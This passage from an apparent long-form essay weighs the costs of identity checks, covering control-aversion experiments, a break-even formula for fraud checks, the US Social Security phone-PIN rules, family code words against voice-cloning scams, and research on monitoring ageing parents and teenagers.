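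In the second version, a computer program replaced the agent with 50% probability. The program always gave as little as it could: nothing if the principal left the choice free and 10 points if she set the minimum. She chose without knowing whether she faced the student or the program, and the student knew this. Only 9% of agents gave less when she set the minimum than when she left the choice free, and the remaining hidden cost, about 2 points, was not statistically significant.

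The third version kept the same possible outcomes but described them differently. The principal began with 20 points and the agent with 110. The agent could either give points or take up to 10, and the principal lost two points for each one taken. The minimum now meant that the agent could not take any. An agent who took 10 finished with 120 points and left the principal with none, just like an agent who gave nothing in the first version. The share of agents who gave less under control fell to 11%, so many people who resent being required to give seem to accept a ban on taking that has the same effect.

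The 9% and 11% represent only three of 33 students and four of 36. Only about a third of agents in the second and third versions gave more than the minimum when free, and only they could have given less when the minimum was imposed. Even so, most of them did not retaliate, and both differences from the first version were statistically significant.

Principals seemed to know when they had a good excuse. In the first version, 23 of 33 insisted on the minimum, compared with 32 of 33 when they might be facing the program and 32 of 36 when the minimum protected their own points. All 33 agents in the program version expected the minimum. Schnedler and Vadovic point out that control that everyone expects reveals little about what the principal thinks of a particular agent. The agents may therefore have had no strong view about whether the minimum was fair, and may simply have learned nothing unpleasant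 from it.

### "I have to check, because you might be a machine"

The principal in the program version has much the same problem as a father who hears his daughter's voice on the telephone. She has to act before she can tell whether she is dealing with a person or a machine, so any precaution she takes against the machine also affects the person. The honest agent can see that she would have to insist on the precaution even if she thought very well of him. Voice cloning gives the father the same kind of excuse, and the fall from 37% to 9% suggests that such an excuse can remove most of the offence.

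The odds in the experiment were extreme, however. Half the principals' partners were machines, a far higher base rate than a parent presumably faces. A formula in the appendix to Schnedler and Vadovic's paper allows for other odds. Let *p* be the chance that the partner is human. By insisting, the principal gains 10 points from each machine and loses whatever a human holds back in response. Leaving the choice free is better for her only if the human's reduction is greater than

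10 × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If half the partners are machines (*p* = one half), the principal loses by insisting only if the human cuts his gift by more than 10 points. If only one partner in a hundred were a machine, a cut of about a tenth of a point would be enough. When machines are rare, a blanket precaution is harder to justify, and the excuse is probably less convincing too, since the agent may doubt that the principal really had machines in mind. Schnedler and Vadovic tested only the case where *p* is one half. A thief with a cloned voice can cause much larger losses than those in the experiment, which strengthens the case for checking even when thieves are rare.

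The experiment's most important limit is that it tested minimum payments, not identity checks. A minimum restricts what a person can do but does not require him to prove anything, and an honest agent cannot fail it the way a daughter can fail an identity check by forgetting a code word. Setting a minimum also did not show the principal whether her partner was human, so no agent experienced being examined and judged genuine.

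Both students had also read the same instructions and knew the odds, whereas a daughter asked to prove her identity may never have heard of voice cloning. The students were strangers who would never deal with each other again, so no agent could feel hurt, as a daughter might, that the principal had failed to recognise him.

### Who minds control

The economist Bruno Frey argued in the 1990s that monitoring does more harm in more personal relationships because there is more goodwill to damage. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer tested this in *Social Distance and Control Aversion* (2015) with 440 German students. Some played in a laboratory, where they had at least seen each other come in, and others played over the internet. In each of ten rounds, agents were paired with a different principal and chose an effort from 1 to 10 for the principal's benefit. The principal could require a minimum effort of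 2 or 3.

Without control, laboratory agents chose an average effort of 3.46 and internet agents 2.79. Under the stricter minimum, both groups chose about 3.6. Control raised effort much more on the internet, partly because agents there were less generous to begin with and partly because they minded control less. In both settings, the principal gained more from control than she lost.

Stronger evidence on closeness comes from a 2008 experiment by Dickinson and Villeval, described by Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer. It compared anonymous strangers with partners who had talked face to face and then worked together repeatedly. Monitoring damaged performance only among the partners who had met. But those partners also had a reputation to protect in later rounds, so closeness may not be the whole explanation. If Frey is right, checks between relatives should damage goodwill more than the laboratory results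 suggest. However, having seen someone in a waiting room is very different from having raised them, so the results may not extend to families.

Nationality has been a poor predictor of how much people mind being controlled. When Ploner and colleagues failed to reproduce the Zurich result in Jena, anonymous referees suggested that students in former East Germany might mind control less than the Swiss. They cited a survey measure of how much people in a country value self-expression, on which East Germany scores below Switzerland. Italy scores between the two, so students in Trento should have minded control more than those in Jena, but they minded it less.

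In a later study, *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) compared Germans who grew up under different governments. They recruited 721 working people, mainly university graduates, to play the ten-round game online. They expected those who had lived in East Germany, with its vast secret police and constant restrictions, to react less to control.

East and West Germans responded differently to control only if they were born before 1980. Older East Germans raised their average effort from 3.6 without control to 4.5 under the stricter minimum, while older West Germans stayed at about 3.8. Among people born in the 1980s, who mostly grew up after reunification, East and West did not differ significantly. Effort without control was nearly the same in both parts of the country, so the older East Germans were no less willing to give but reacted less negatively to control.

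The evidence has weak points. The difference between East and West was clear in the first five rounds but not significant in the last five. Only four players, chosen by lottery, received any money, and the Jena experiments suggest that people are more averse to control when little is at stake.

Two attitudes also predicted how agents reacted, after allowing for their background. Agents who expected many principals to impose control reacted less to it, which fits the Mannheim result. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer also asked participants to imagine lending 10 euros to a stranger who had forgotten their wallet in a shop, and how likely the stranger was to send the money back. Those who expected repayment were more averse to control, significantly so under the stricter minimum. Sex, field of study and type of job made no significant difference.

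A request for proof may therefore hurt trusting people most, at least until they come to expect it. Hour-long games between strangers cannot settle how quickly that happens, and field studies of monitored staff are a better source. The calm of older East Germans does not make habituation look attractive, since they acquired it under a government that spied on them.

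## Counting the cost to honest people

Even an identity check that offends nobody takes time and sometimes turns away people who are who they say they are. Whether it is worth making depends on how much theft it prevents and how much honest people lose in total.

### A break-even rule

Take a single contact, such as a phone call to a bank. With probability *p*, the base rate, the caller is an impostor. The check stops an impostor with probability *d* and so prevents a loss *L*, which makes the average saving per call *p* × *d* × *L*. With probability 1 − *p* the caller is honest. Every honest caller loses *c* in friction, and a fraction *f* of them also fail the check, at a further cost *r* (a second call, a trip to a branch, a bill paid late). The check is worth making if

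*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × (*c* + *f* × *r*).

Suppose that one contact in 10,000 comes from an impostor, and that the check catches 90% of impostors but also fails 2% of honest people. A million contacts then include 100 impostors, of whom the check catches 90, and 999,900 honest people, of whom 19,998 fail. About 222 honest people fail for each impostor caught. An agent who treated every failure as a theft would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

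Suppose honest people value their time at $15 an hour, the check takes two minutes (*c* = $0.50) and a false rejection leads to 80 minutes of repeated calls (*r* = $20). Each honest caller loses time worth 90 cents on average, and the check breaks even only if an impostor would otherwise have stolen about $10,000. If the check never rejected an honest person, the break-even figure would still be about $5,600, because everyone would still spend the two minutes.

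The rule is easy to misapply when a check deters thieves. An impostor who hears about the check and never calls isn't counted among those caught, even though the check prevented a theft. So *p* has to be the rate of fraud that would occur without the check, and *d* has to include the impostors it deterred.

Social cost adds two terms to the right-hand side. Let *s* be the average hurt from being asked, and *h* the extra hurt to an honest person who fails the check and feels treated as a thief. The cost per honest person becomes *c* + *s* + *f* × (*r* + *h*). If being asked bothers the average caller as much as losing a dollar, the break-even loss in the example rises from about $10,000 to about $21,000.

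Nobody seems to have measured *s* in dollars for an identity check, and it probably varies a great deal. In the Mannheim experiment, most of the resentment disappeared when the principal had an obvious reason to insist on the minimum. *s* is negative for someone who is glad of the protection. In families, *s* may be nearly the whole cost of a check, since saying a code word takes a few seconds.

### Checking only risky requests

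Most calls to a bank give a thief nothing to steal. Suppose that 1% of contacts ask to send money somewhere new, and that 90 of the 100 impostors are in that group because that is how they get paid. Checking only those requests raises *p* from 0.01% to 0.9%. With the same check and the same prices, a million contacts look like this:

| | Check every contact | Check only requests to move money |
|---|---|---|
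| People checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Impostors caught | 90 | 81 |
| Honest people who fail | 19,998 | 198 |
| Honest failures per impostor caught | 222 | 2.4 |
| Loss at which the check breaks even | about $10,000 | about $110 |

The bank catches nine fewer impostors and spares 990,000 people the check. Choosing whom to check by type of request also avoids singling anyone out, since every customer who asks to move money faces the same questions.

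The weakness of checking only some requests is that thieves adapt. If a bank checks payments but not changes of address, a thief can change the address first, so that the bank's warning letter goes to the wrong house. The sums in the table are correct only as long as the unchecked requests are harmless.

### Herley and the minute a day

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research used the same kind of reasoning to argue that people who ignore security advice are behaving sensibly, because the advice takes effort from everybody every day and helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. By his test, advice does more good than harm only if the cost of following it is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is the reduction in a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm a victim suffers.

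His main example is phishing, in which criminals lure people to copies of real websites. He estimated that 0.37% of American users fell for it each year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours recovering. That averages 2.2 minutes a year per user. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. If the time of 180 million online adults is valued at twice the minimum wage, the checking would cost $15.9 billion a year and the recovery $96 million.

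Herley also estimated the cost of false rejection, though he didn't use that term. If one in ten of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed an agent's help to reset a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million. He estimated phishing losses for the whole United States at $60 million.

The obvious objection is that a loss averaging a few cents per head of population can still ruin the family that bears it. Herley answered that advisers usually quote the worst case, which exaggerates the average harm by a factor of 1/*p*, and that American banks reimbursed nearly all such losses. At his victimisation rate, a minute a day of effort would be worthwhile only if the average victim lost the equivalent of 1,644 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Some victims do lose that much, but the average phishing victim in 2009 lost far less.

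The reply is stronger where nobody reimburses the victim. The American rules that Herley relied on cover transfers the customer did not authorise, so a parent who personally sends a ransom after hearing a cloned voice may get nothing back. People also buy insurance, which costs more on average than it pays out, because one large loss hurts more than many small ones of the same total. In the break-even rule, *L* should therefore measure harm and not just dollars, and a $5,000 loss may count for much more if it was the rent. This raises *L* for poor households in particular, but *L* must still be multiplied by *p*.

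People reported $20.9 billion in losses from all kinds of internet crime to the FBI for 2025, more than the $15.9 billion Herley estimated in 2009 for a minute a day of people's time. A daily minute that prevented most of that crime might now save more than it cost, but people's time is also worth more than it was in 2009, and no single habit prevents most internet crime.

### Social Security: 40% of what?

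The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits to some 70 million people, had to make these choices in public in 2025. Until that April, people could change the bank account that received their benefits by calling its national number and confirming personal details in the agency's records. In March the agency announced that people would no longer be able to do this, or apply for benefits, by phone alone, and would have to prove their identity online or at an office.

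The Social Security Administration argued in *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (2025) that about 40% of direct-deposit fraud involved somebody phoning to change bank details. An engineer in Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, told Fox News that 40% of the *calls* to change bank details came from fraudsters. Musk and Vice President J.D. Vance repeated versions of the claim, according to *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* in Nextgov/FCW, a news site covering government technology.

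Here *p* is the share of phone calls that are frauds, and the share of frauds that come by phone is a poor guide to it. *Direct Deposit Changes by Social Security Administration 800-number Staff* (2025), from the agency's Office of the Inspector General, estimates that thieves diverted the payments of about 1,197 people through phone changes in the last three months of 2023, or roughly 400 a month. In October 2024, staff on the same line changed bank details for 74,916 people. If the two periods are comparable, a rough estimate is that one change in 190 was fraudulent, or 0.5%, some 75 times less than the figure given on television.

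The auditors also listened to 225 recorded calls from October 2024 and judged that staff had not properly verified 77 of the callers. They found no stolen payment among the 77. This is weak evidence that the checks were unnecessary, because at a rate of one fraud in 190 they should have expected to find at most one in a sample that small.

### Two probable frauds in 110,000 claims

After protests from AARP and others, the agency dropped its plan to end phone applications. From 14 April it instead checked them with anti-fraud software, holding each claim for three days during the check. Anyone the software flagged had to prove their identity at an office.

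By mid-May the agency had screened more than 110,000 phone claims and found two that were probably fraudulent, according to an internal document obtained by Nextgov/FCW. The software had flagged fewer than 1% of claims as potentially fraudulent. Processing of retirement claims had slowed by 25%, which the document described as a "degradation of public service".

Two in 110,000 is one in 55,000, so if the delay cost each applicant just one dollar in worry or late income, the agency would have needed to save $55,000 per fraud to break even. The agency published only an upper limit of 1% for the share of applicants the software marked, so the software may have marked as many as 550 people for each probable fraud.

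The agency ended the hold on 17 May but kept the software. This was sensible given the figures, since the hold caused most of the friction and the software did the detecting. The hold was only one cause of the backlog. In AARP's *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone*, a union official calls it a factor but blames staff shortages more, while an agency spokesperson points to the large number of baby boomers reaching 65.

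The check might have found only two frauds because it had frightened the others away. Leland Dudek, who had been acting commissioner, told Nextgov/FCW that the agency had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. In Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, a spokesperson added that between 29 March and 26 April new tools had flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers after a phone request to change bank details failed a security measure. Up to 72% of those people did not try again, which the spokesperson took as a strong sign that many attempts were not legitimate. The agency put the savings at $19.9 million.

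These figures concern changes of bank details, so they can't show that the hold on *claims* deterred anybody. They also don't distinguish honest pensioners who failed a check and gave up from thieves who did the same. If all of the roughly 14,400 people who gave up were thieves, the rate of attempted theft would have been about 36 times the rate of successful theft that the auditors estimated for late 2023. Failed attempts and rising fraud could explain some of that gap, but it seems likelier that many of the 14,400 were honest. The savings work out at about $1,000 per flagged number. The victims in the auditors' study lost about $1,850 each on average, so savings of that size would require roughly half of the flagged requests to have been thefts.

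To measure deterrence, the agency would have to compare fraud before and after the check, or ring a sample of the people who gave up and ask them why. It does not appear to have published results from either.

### The one-time PIN

In late April, the Social Security Administration introduced a one-time code for changing bank details, called the Security Authentication PIN, which callers had to get through an online account. On 18 July it proposed extending this to four more phone services: changing an address, checking on a claim, getting a tax statement, and getting a letter confirming benefits. The agency estimated that 3.4 million more people would have to go to an office, Axios reported in *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025).

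AARP objected, and within days an agency spokesperson told Axios that the agency had "always" meant the extension to be optional, but it did not correct its filing until 31 July. The new filing seemed to let callers who failed the PIN check answer the old questions instead, while staff still had instructions to demand the PIN for changes of bank details. Biometric Update's *Social Security Admin eases phone ID verification rules, but confusion persists* quotes a union leader who called it "reckless chaos".

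The rules for bank details as of 31 March 2026 are in the Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. They work as follows:

- A person who calls to change their bank details joins a queue, and a technician rings back.
- The person signs in to their online account, which they can open only by uploading an identity document and a selfie, and generates an eight-digit PIN. It is valid for three hours. They read it to the technician, who makes the change if it matches.
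- People without an account, or whose PIN fails repeatedly, can make the change online, ask their bank to do it, or visit an office.
- In cases of "dire need", a manager can let someone who can neither use the PIN nor reach an office answer the old security questions.
- Relatives who manage somebody's benefits must use the PIN to make the change by phone. Organisations that do so, such as nursing homes, are exempt.

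All other phone services still rely on the old questions. The agency has thus ended up checking the riskiest request strictly and the rest lightly, much as the break-even rule recommends. One gap is the change of address, which a thief can still attempt by answering questions. The auditors describe a thief who changed a Nebraska woman's address and bank details. The agency sent its notice of the change to the new address, in North Carolina, and she missed a $1,084 payment.

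The PIN also creates a risk of fraud. A member of the public pointed out that codes sent by text message usually come with a warning never to share them, whereas this one has to be read out to a stranger. The agency replied in its *Addendum to the Supporting Statement* that the PIN screen tells people to give the code only to the technician they are speaking to. But the technician makes the call, and a pensioner can't easily tell a technician from a thief who calls first.

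### Was the PIN worth it?

Direct-deposit fraud was a problem before anyone in DOGE mentioned it. Wasko reported for Federal News Radio that the inspector general identified 23,192 people who had several changes to their bank details and missed $28.3 million in payments between September 2011 and June 2012. The agency says cases rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, increasingly through phone calls. In the auditors' sample of 82 victims, 19 had still not received replacement payments in April 2025, at least 16 months after the thefts began.

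Critics of the new rule had also underestimated phone fraud. In May 2025 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a Washington research institute that opposed the rule, estimated that it probably affected hundreds of people a year. After the audit, the Center raised its estimate to about 5,000.

The agency told commenters, "We did not conduct a cost-benefit analysis for the SAP process" (SAP is its abbreviation for the PIN), but its estimates can be used for a crude one. It expects about 529,000 people a year to complete the PIN, 26,000 to fail it, and nearly 2.1 million to drop out and use another method. It values their time at $23.47 an hour.

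| Per year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Callers' and visitors' time, including waiting | $28.5 million |
| Cost to the government | $14.5 million |
| Travel to offices (the Center's 1 million hours, at the agency's rate) | $23.5 million |
| Phone fraud, from the late-2023 audit | $8.9 million |
| Phone fraud, if Dudek's $100 million for all channels is right and 42% is by phone | $42 million |

By the auditors' figure, the PIN costs far more than it could save even if it stopped every theft. By Dudek's figure, it roughly breaks even before travel costs and costs more than it saves once they are included. Both comparisons are imprecise. The auditors counted only changes made by staff on the national number, while the agency's costs cover a wider group. Some of the people in the cost estimate would have visited an office anyway, and many can avoid the trip by asking their bank.

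If the PIN protects all of the roughly 4,800 victims a year implied by the audit, it costs $9,000 to spare one person a stolen payment, or about $14,000 with travel. The victims lost about $1,850 each. The expense might be worthwhile for a widow living on that payment, but a quicker replacement would probably help her more cheaply.

The agency says direct-deposit fraud is now "at an all-time low". It credits all its measures together, and several began at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much the PIN contributed.

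These calculations mostly leave out social cost. The Center pointed out that people often change banks at bad moments, such as after a spouse dies, when their health fails or when a thief has emptied their account. The agency agreed to describe this "psychological cost" more fully in its paperwork but left it out of its numerical estimate of the burden. On the Social Security Administration's blog, one reader wrote that she had tried everything to get the PIN, that her payment was due the next day, and that she could not pay her bills.

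## Code words and checks in families

A family can set up an identity check in five minutes without software or staff. Its members agree on a secret word, and anyone who phones with an urgent request has to say it. The main drawbacks are that someone may forget the word and that asking for it is awkward.

### Agreeing on a word

*Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word*, a guide from the American non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, advises choosing something outsiders could not guess, which rules out birthdays and pet names. Relatives should share the word in person or over an encrypted channel, practise it occasionally, perhaps as a game, and change it if anybody posts a hint online. They can store it in a password manager, but should also memorise it in case they lose their phones.

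An inside joke can serve as a family code word if outsiders can't understand it. Chang (2021), in *Why your family's secret language is good for kids*, describes a Toronto household whose grandmother arrives with "nunch". Chang writes that private words can strengthen a family's bonds, and a code word chosen from them might feel less like a password. The Toronto family would need a different word, because National Geographic has published "nunch".

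Families are often casual about the secrets they already share. *Understanding How People Share Passwords* (Moh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 American adults who shared online accounts, mostly with partners, children and parents. People had passed on 58% of the passwords by word of mouth and 39% by email, text or instant message. One person had made up the password alone in 89% of cases, and people had chosen it together in 5%.

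Texting a code word to relatives, or choosing it without them, would weaken it. A texted word stays in the message history, where a thief who breaks into the account can find it. A slip of paper in a kitchen drawer is probably safer, because the thief is usually far away. A grandmother who receives the word from her son-in-law also has less reason to remember it than if she had helped choose it.

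### Who says it to whom

The caller who wants money should say the word, and the relative who answers should never say it first or hint at it. Kidpower, an American child-safety organisation, gives an example of how easily someone can reveal the word. A stranger asks a child whether the family's word is "sea anemone", and the child corrects him by saying it is "octopus".

Adults can make the same mistake by giving a caller a name. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in a retirement home in the north-eastern United States. When one woman asked a caller his name, he asked whether his grandma didn't know it. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. If she had said "Is that you, Tom?", he would have had a name to use. The Surrey Police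 and Crime Commissioner's *Question EVERYTHING*, a British fraud guide, warns people never to prompt a caller with personal information.

A thief can copy a mother's voice as easily as a daughter's, so the daughter must be free to ask for the code word too. She should refuse to give it to anyone who calls her and demands it. *Safe Phrases*, a campaign for family code words by the British bank Starling, promises that the bank will never ask customers for theirs.

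A code word works like a password that rarely changes, so anyone who hears it can reuse it. A thief could call a daughter in her mother's voice, get her to say the word, and use it on the real mother a minute later. Changing the word after each use limits the damage.

If callers say the code word unprompted whenever they ask for money, nobody has to voice a doubt. Saying it first is reasonably safe when a daughter has dialled her father's number herself, because the person who picks up is almost certainly her father.

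### When somebody forgets it

A frightened person may not remember a word she last used two years ago. Suppose a real daughter in trouble would remember it 80% of the time, and a thief would know it 1% of the time. Her father's estimate of the chance that the caller is a thief should then change like this:

| Before he asks | If the caller gives the word | If the caller can't give it |
|---|---|---|
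| 10% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 50% | 1% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 98% |

If a caller who says she is a man's daughter gives the correct code word, he can be nearly certain it is her, unless he was already almost sure of a fraud. A missing word is much weaker evidence. If he thought the chance of fraud was 10%, a caller's failure to give the word raises it to 35%, so the caller is still probably his daughter. If his daughter had practiced enough to remember the word 95% of the time, the same failure would raise it to 69%.

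A family also needs to agree on what to do when someone forgets the code word, such as ringing back or trying another relative. A father who just hangs up may leave his daughter without help in a hospital. Dan Woods, a digital security executive and former intelligence officer, has rehearsed a code word with his daughters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family 'safe word' against AI voice-spoofing scams?*. He admits to being "a little over the top" about safety, but rehearsing probably makes his daughters more likely to remember the word.

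### How panic defeats it

A code word protects only a parent who remembers to ask for it. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call to Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian mother. A man told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. Del Mastro heard what sounded like her daughter in a panic, saying that she loved her, before the voice cut off. The man ordered her not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to leave the house.

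She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When she could not find her daughter at the grocery store where the callers had promised to release her, she phoned. Her daughter had been at work the whole time.

It would have been hard for Del Mastro to use a code word, because the supposed daughter was hardly on the line. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, explains that scammers play the cloned voice for only a few seconds at a time, mixed with sobbing, and then the parent is talking to the supposed kidnapper. His refusal to put the daughter back on proves little, since a real kidnapper might refuse too. But the parent can tell him to ask her for the code word, which he could do only if he were really holding her.

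In a survey of more than 3,000 British adults for Starling Bank, 8% said they would send whatever money a friend or relative asked for, even if the call seemed strange (CNN, 2024).

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study published by the German research centre CISPA, tested scam calls that used cloned voices on seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent a voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice that appeared to come from that person's number. The calls were highly persuasive. Participants in both roles thought the trick would work especially well if the caller claimed a family emergency. The only immediate defence they saw was a code word that a scammer could not easily guess.

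The experiment comes closer to a real scam than the listening tests do, but only seven people answered calls, too few to show how often a cloned voice fools a relative or friend. Even if all seven had done what the caller asked, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be as low as 59%. Study volunteers also risk little by going along with a strange request. The participants suggested code words themselves, but their support for the idea does not show that they would have remembered to ask for one.

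### Calling back or asking a personal question

A family without a code word, or with one that somebody has forgotten, has two other simple checks.

| | Code word | Call-back | Personal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Agree on a word and remember it | Save the relative's number | None |
| How an honest relative fails | Forgets the word | Has lost the phone or can't answer | Misremembers the detail |
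| How a thief passes | Overhears the word or coaxes it out | Has taken over the relative's number | Finds the answer online |

A call-back works even when a thief has faked the number on the screen, because the new call goes to the relative's real phone. It would have saved Del Mastro five hours and $5,400. But it fails if the relative doesn't pick up. WeLiveSecurity warns that thieves may follow social media and strike while the supposed victim is abroad and not checking the phone. Several of LaRubbio's participants raised the same problem, and one suggested asking the caller who else in the family knows about the emergency, then ringing that person.

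Calling back is also the least personal of the checks. If a father calls his daughter back and she answers, she has proved who she is without having to pass a test. But if the first call was real, he has had to hang up on a crying child, and he may not be able to reach her again if she was using a stranger's phone.

A personal question needs no preparation, and the Surrey guide suggests asking for exact details of a shared memory. This works only if the details aren't public. About half of American adults take quizzes or surveys or download free apps on social media, according to AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud*, and their answers can reveal the facts used in security questions. Forgetting a shared memory can also be more upsetting than forgetting a code word. A daughter who can't remember the holiday her father asks about may feel that she has let him down.

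Families mostly use code words so that a child can check an adult who offers to take the child somewhere. Kidpower advises against relying on them for many children. It describes a girl at an amusement park who asked a strange man for her family's code word instead of going straight to the ticket collector. He used the time to come closer and tried to grab her, but she ran away. Kidpower prefers to teach children to say "I have to check first" and go to an adult in charge, even when they know the person.

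The National Cybersecurity Alliance also suggests switching to a video call, reasoning that a thief is less likely to have faked both sound and picture. That helps less now that criminals can fake live video, and it doesn't help someone who can't see the picture. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of identity checks on blind and low-vision people, describes a participant who knew older people targeted by fake emergency calls. Her family agreed on code words without any official advice.

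### Who recommends code words, and who has one

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advised families to create a secret word or phrase. The bureau repeated the advice in a later warning about kidnappers' faked "proof of life" videos, according to TechRadar's *FBI warns of kidnapping scams as hackers turn to AI*. The 2024 notice also tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words, which is doubtful advice given how poorly listeners did in the experiments.

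Nobody seems to have tested whether families with a code word lose less money, and no published survey seems to show how many families have one. LaRubbio and colleagues say that many of their 37 participants had agreed on code words with relatives, but give no count. AARP's survey of 1,696 American adults reports that 85% lock their phones and about 35% use distinctly different passwords for every account, but it gives no figure for code words.

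The Starling survey found that 28% of British adults believed a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, while 46% had not heard of such scams. But Starling says on its campaign page that its own customers have not reported voice cloning as a problem. The survey may have included many ordinary scam calls that people attributed to AI, as well as failed scam attempts that nobody reported.

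Australian researchers have worked on how to start family conversations that might lead to a code word. The ADM+S Centre's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026) describes how they worked with community organisations and a museum to develop and test online tools, printed cards and guides on AI voices. The digital mentors and community class leaders who attended their workshops reported that people often learn about AI best from local contacts they trust. The resulting advice includes agreeing on a family safe word or question.

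According to the project, shame keeps many victims silent. A grandfather who lost money to a fake grandson and told nobody can't warn the rest of the family, and they have less reason to agree on a code word. The project was about teaching materials, so it doesn't show how many families adopted one.

### Secrets as a sign of trust

No study seems to have measured how a code word affects a relationship, for instance by asking half of a group of families to adopt one and comparing how relatives in the two halves felt about each other a year later. LaRubbio's participants thought shared knowledge was a strong protection, but they were the people who would ask the questions. The researchers did not interview the grandchildren who would have to prove who they were.

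Research on passwords suggests that relatives already treat some secrets as a sign of closeness. Moh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which couples and households shared accounts partly to reinforce trust, and adolescents shared them to affirm it. In their own survey, however, most sharing required little trust. 91% of participants shared a streaming or music account, but only 11% shared a financial one.

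Checks designed for one person can get in the way of couples who share accounts. Faklaris (2021) reports in *Account sharing sheds light on social cybersecurity* that her group at Carnegie Mellon University found couples avoiding two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a tap on a phone. They avoided it mainly because one partner could not log in when the other was not there to answer the prompt.

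If handing over a password shows trust, refusing may look like distrust or secrecy. This inference is plausible, but Moh and colleagues did not study refusals. People can have innocent reasons to refuse. Almost a third of the study's participants used a personal password, or a variant of it, on a shared account, so the password for a film service might also open somebody's email. People kept the old password on 264 of the 398 accounts that began as personal and later became shared. Moh and colleagues also cite research on partners who used shared accounts for surveillance or struggled to stop sharing after a break-up.

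Relatives can use a code word to recognise one another, but unlike a shared password, it doesn't let them read each other's messages or see what they spend. A teenager or a newly married partner can agree to one without giving up any privacy, even if they would refuse to share a phone PIN. That may make a code word a better token of trust than a password, provided that everyone in the family has to use it.

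### Checking on an ageing parent

Adult children who look through a parent's calls and bank statements usually doubt the parent's judgment, not the parent's identity or honesty. A parent can find that harder to forgive from a child they raised.

In *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when relatives think an older person is being cheated. They used AI models to sort 13,082 posts from Reddit and 3,933 from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. Relatives had noticed the suspected scam in 74% of the Reddit posts. Where a post recorded the older person's reaction, that person resisted the warning or stayed involved with the scammer in 68% of cases.

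The reaction depended on the kind of scam. People resisted or stayed involved in 28% of phishing or stolen-account cases and 32% of cases where the scammer posed as an authority, but in 86% of investment scams and 91% of romance scams. A fake police officer offers little that the victim would want to keep, but an online companion may offer kindness. One mother told her child that even if her companion was not real, he was "someone that talks kindly to her". A code word does not help in such cases because the scammer has never claimed to be a relative.

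Among Reddit posts that recorded an outcome, 66% of those about fake relatives described stopping the scam before any money was lost, compared with 14% of those about romance scams. One uncle kept a scammer posing as his child talking for a while before revealing that he had never had children.

Older people who accepted a warning usually ended up with different protection from those who rejected it:

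| What relatives did (Reddit) | Older person accepted the warning | Older person resisted or stayed involved |
|---|---|---|
| Locked accounts or changed passwords | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| Monitored phone or online communications | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Took over finances | 4.0% | 7.2% |

Families seem to turn to surveillance when persuasion fails, but surveillance may not work either. One relative who took control of an older person's accounts reported that the scammer began coaching the victim on how to win control back. Damaged family relationships were mentioned in 24% of posts about repeated or continuing scams, compared with 4% of posts about single incidents. It is unclear from the posts whether the scam, the lost money or the relatives' response did the damage. The posts also mostly give the relatives' side, and people who post on such forums often could not solve the problem at home.

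A parent has some right to make bad decisions. The child of a 72-year-old asked on Reddit when an adult who handles money badly becomes so vulnerable that the law should step in. Neither the commenters nor the researchers had a clear answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that banks could hold a sudden large transfer until a relative the customer chose in advance approves it. The parent would then decide who checks and what they may see before any dispute over a scam.

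LaRubbio's participants valued their relatives' advice, though it had drawbacks. One followed a grandson's rule that anyone with something important to say would leave a message, and participants said they had missed urgent medical news by ignoring unknown callers. Arshad cites a Gallup survey that found no difference in scam victimisation by age. A family therefore has good reason to ask a 30-year-old son to follow the same rules as his 75-year-old mother, and if he does, she has less cause to feel singled out.

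### Checking on a teenager

Parents check on teenagers to find out where they are, who they are with and whether they are telling the truth. Researchers used to assume that parents learned these things by watching. They called parents' knowledge of their children's friends, whereabouts and spending "monitoring", and found that teenagers whose parents knew more got into less trouble.

The psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr pointed out in *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (2000) that such studies measured what parents knew but not how they learned it. They surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents and distinguished three sources of knowledge: what the child volunteered, what the parents learned by asking, and what they learned through rules, such as requiring permission to go out. Parents' knowledge was most closely tied to what children volunteered. In a companion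 study of 1,186 teenagers that year, those who felt controlled were worse adjusted.

These studies measured families at a single point in time, so the cause may run the other way. A boy who spends his evenings at chess club has little reason to hide it. Later studies followed families over time, including a 2010 study by Kerr, Stattin and William Burk of 938 Swedish teenagers over two years. What teenagers told their parents predicted what the parents later knew, whether the same person reported on both or parents and teenagers each reported on one. Parents' efforts to monitor their teenagers did not predict what they later knew.

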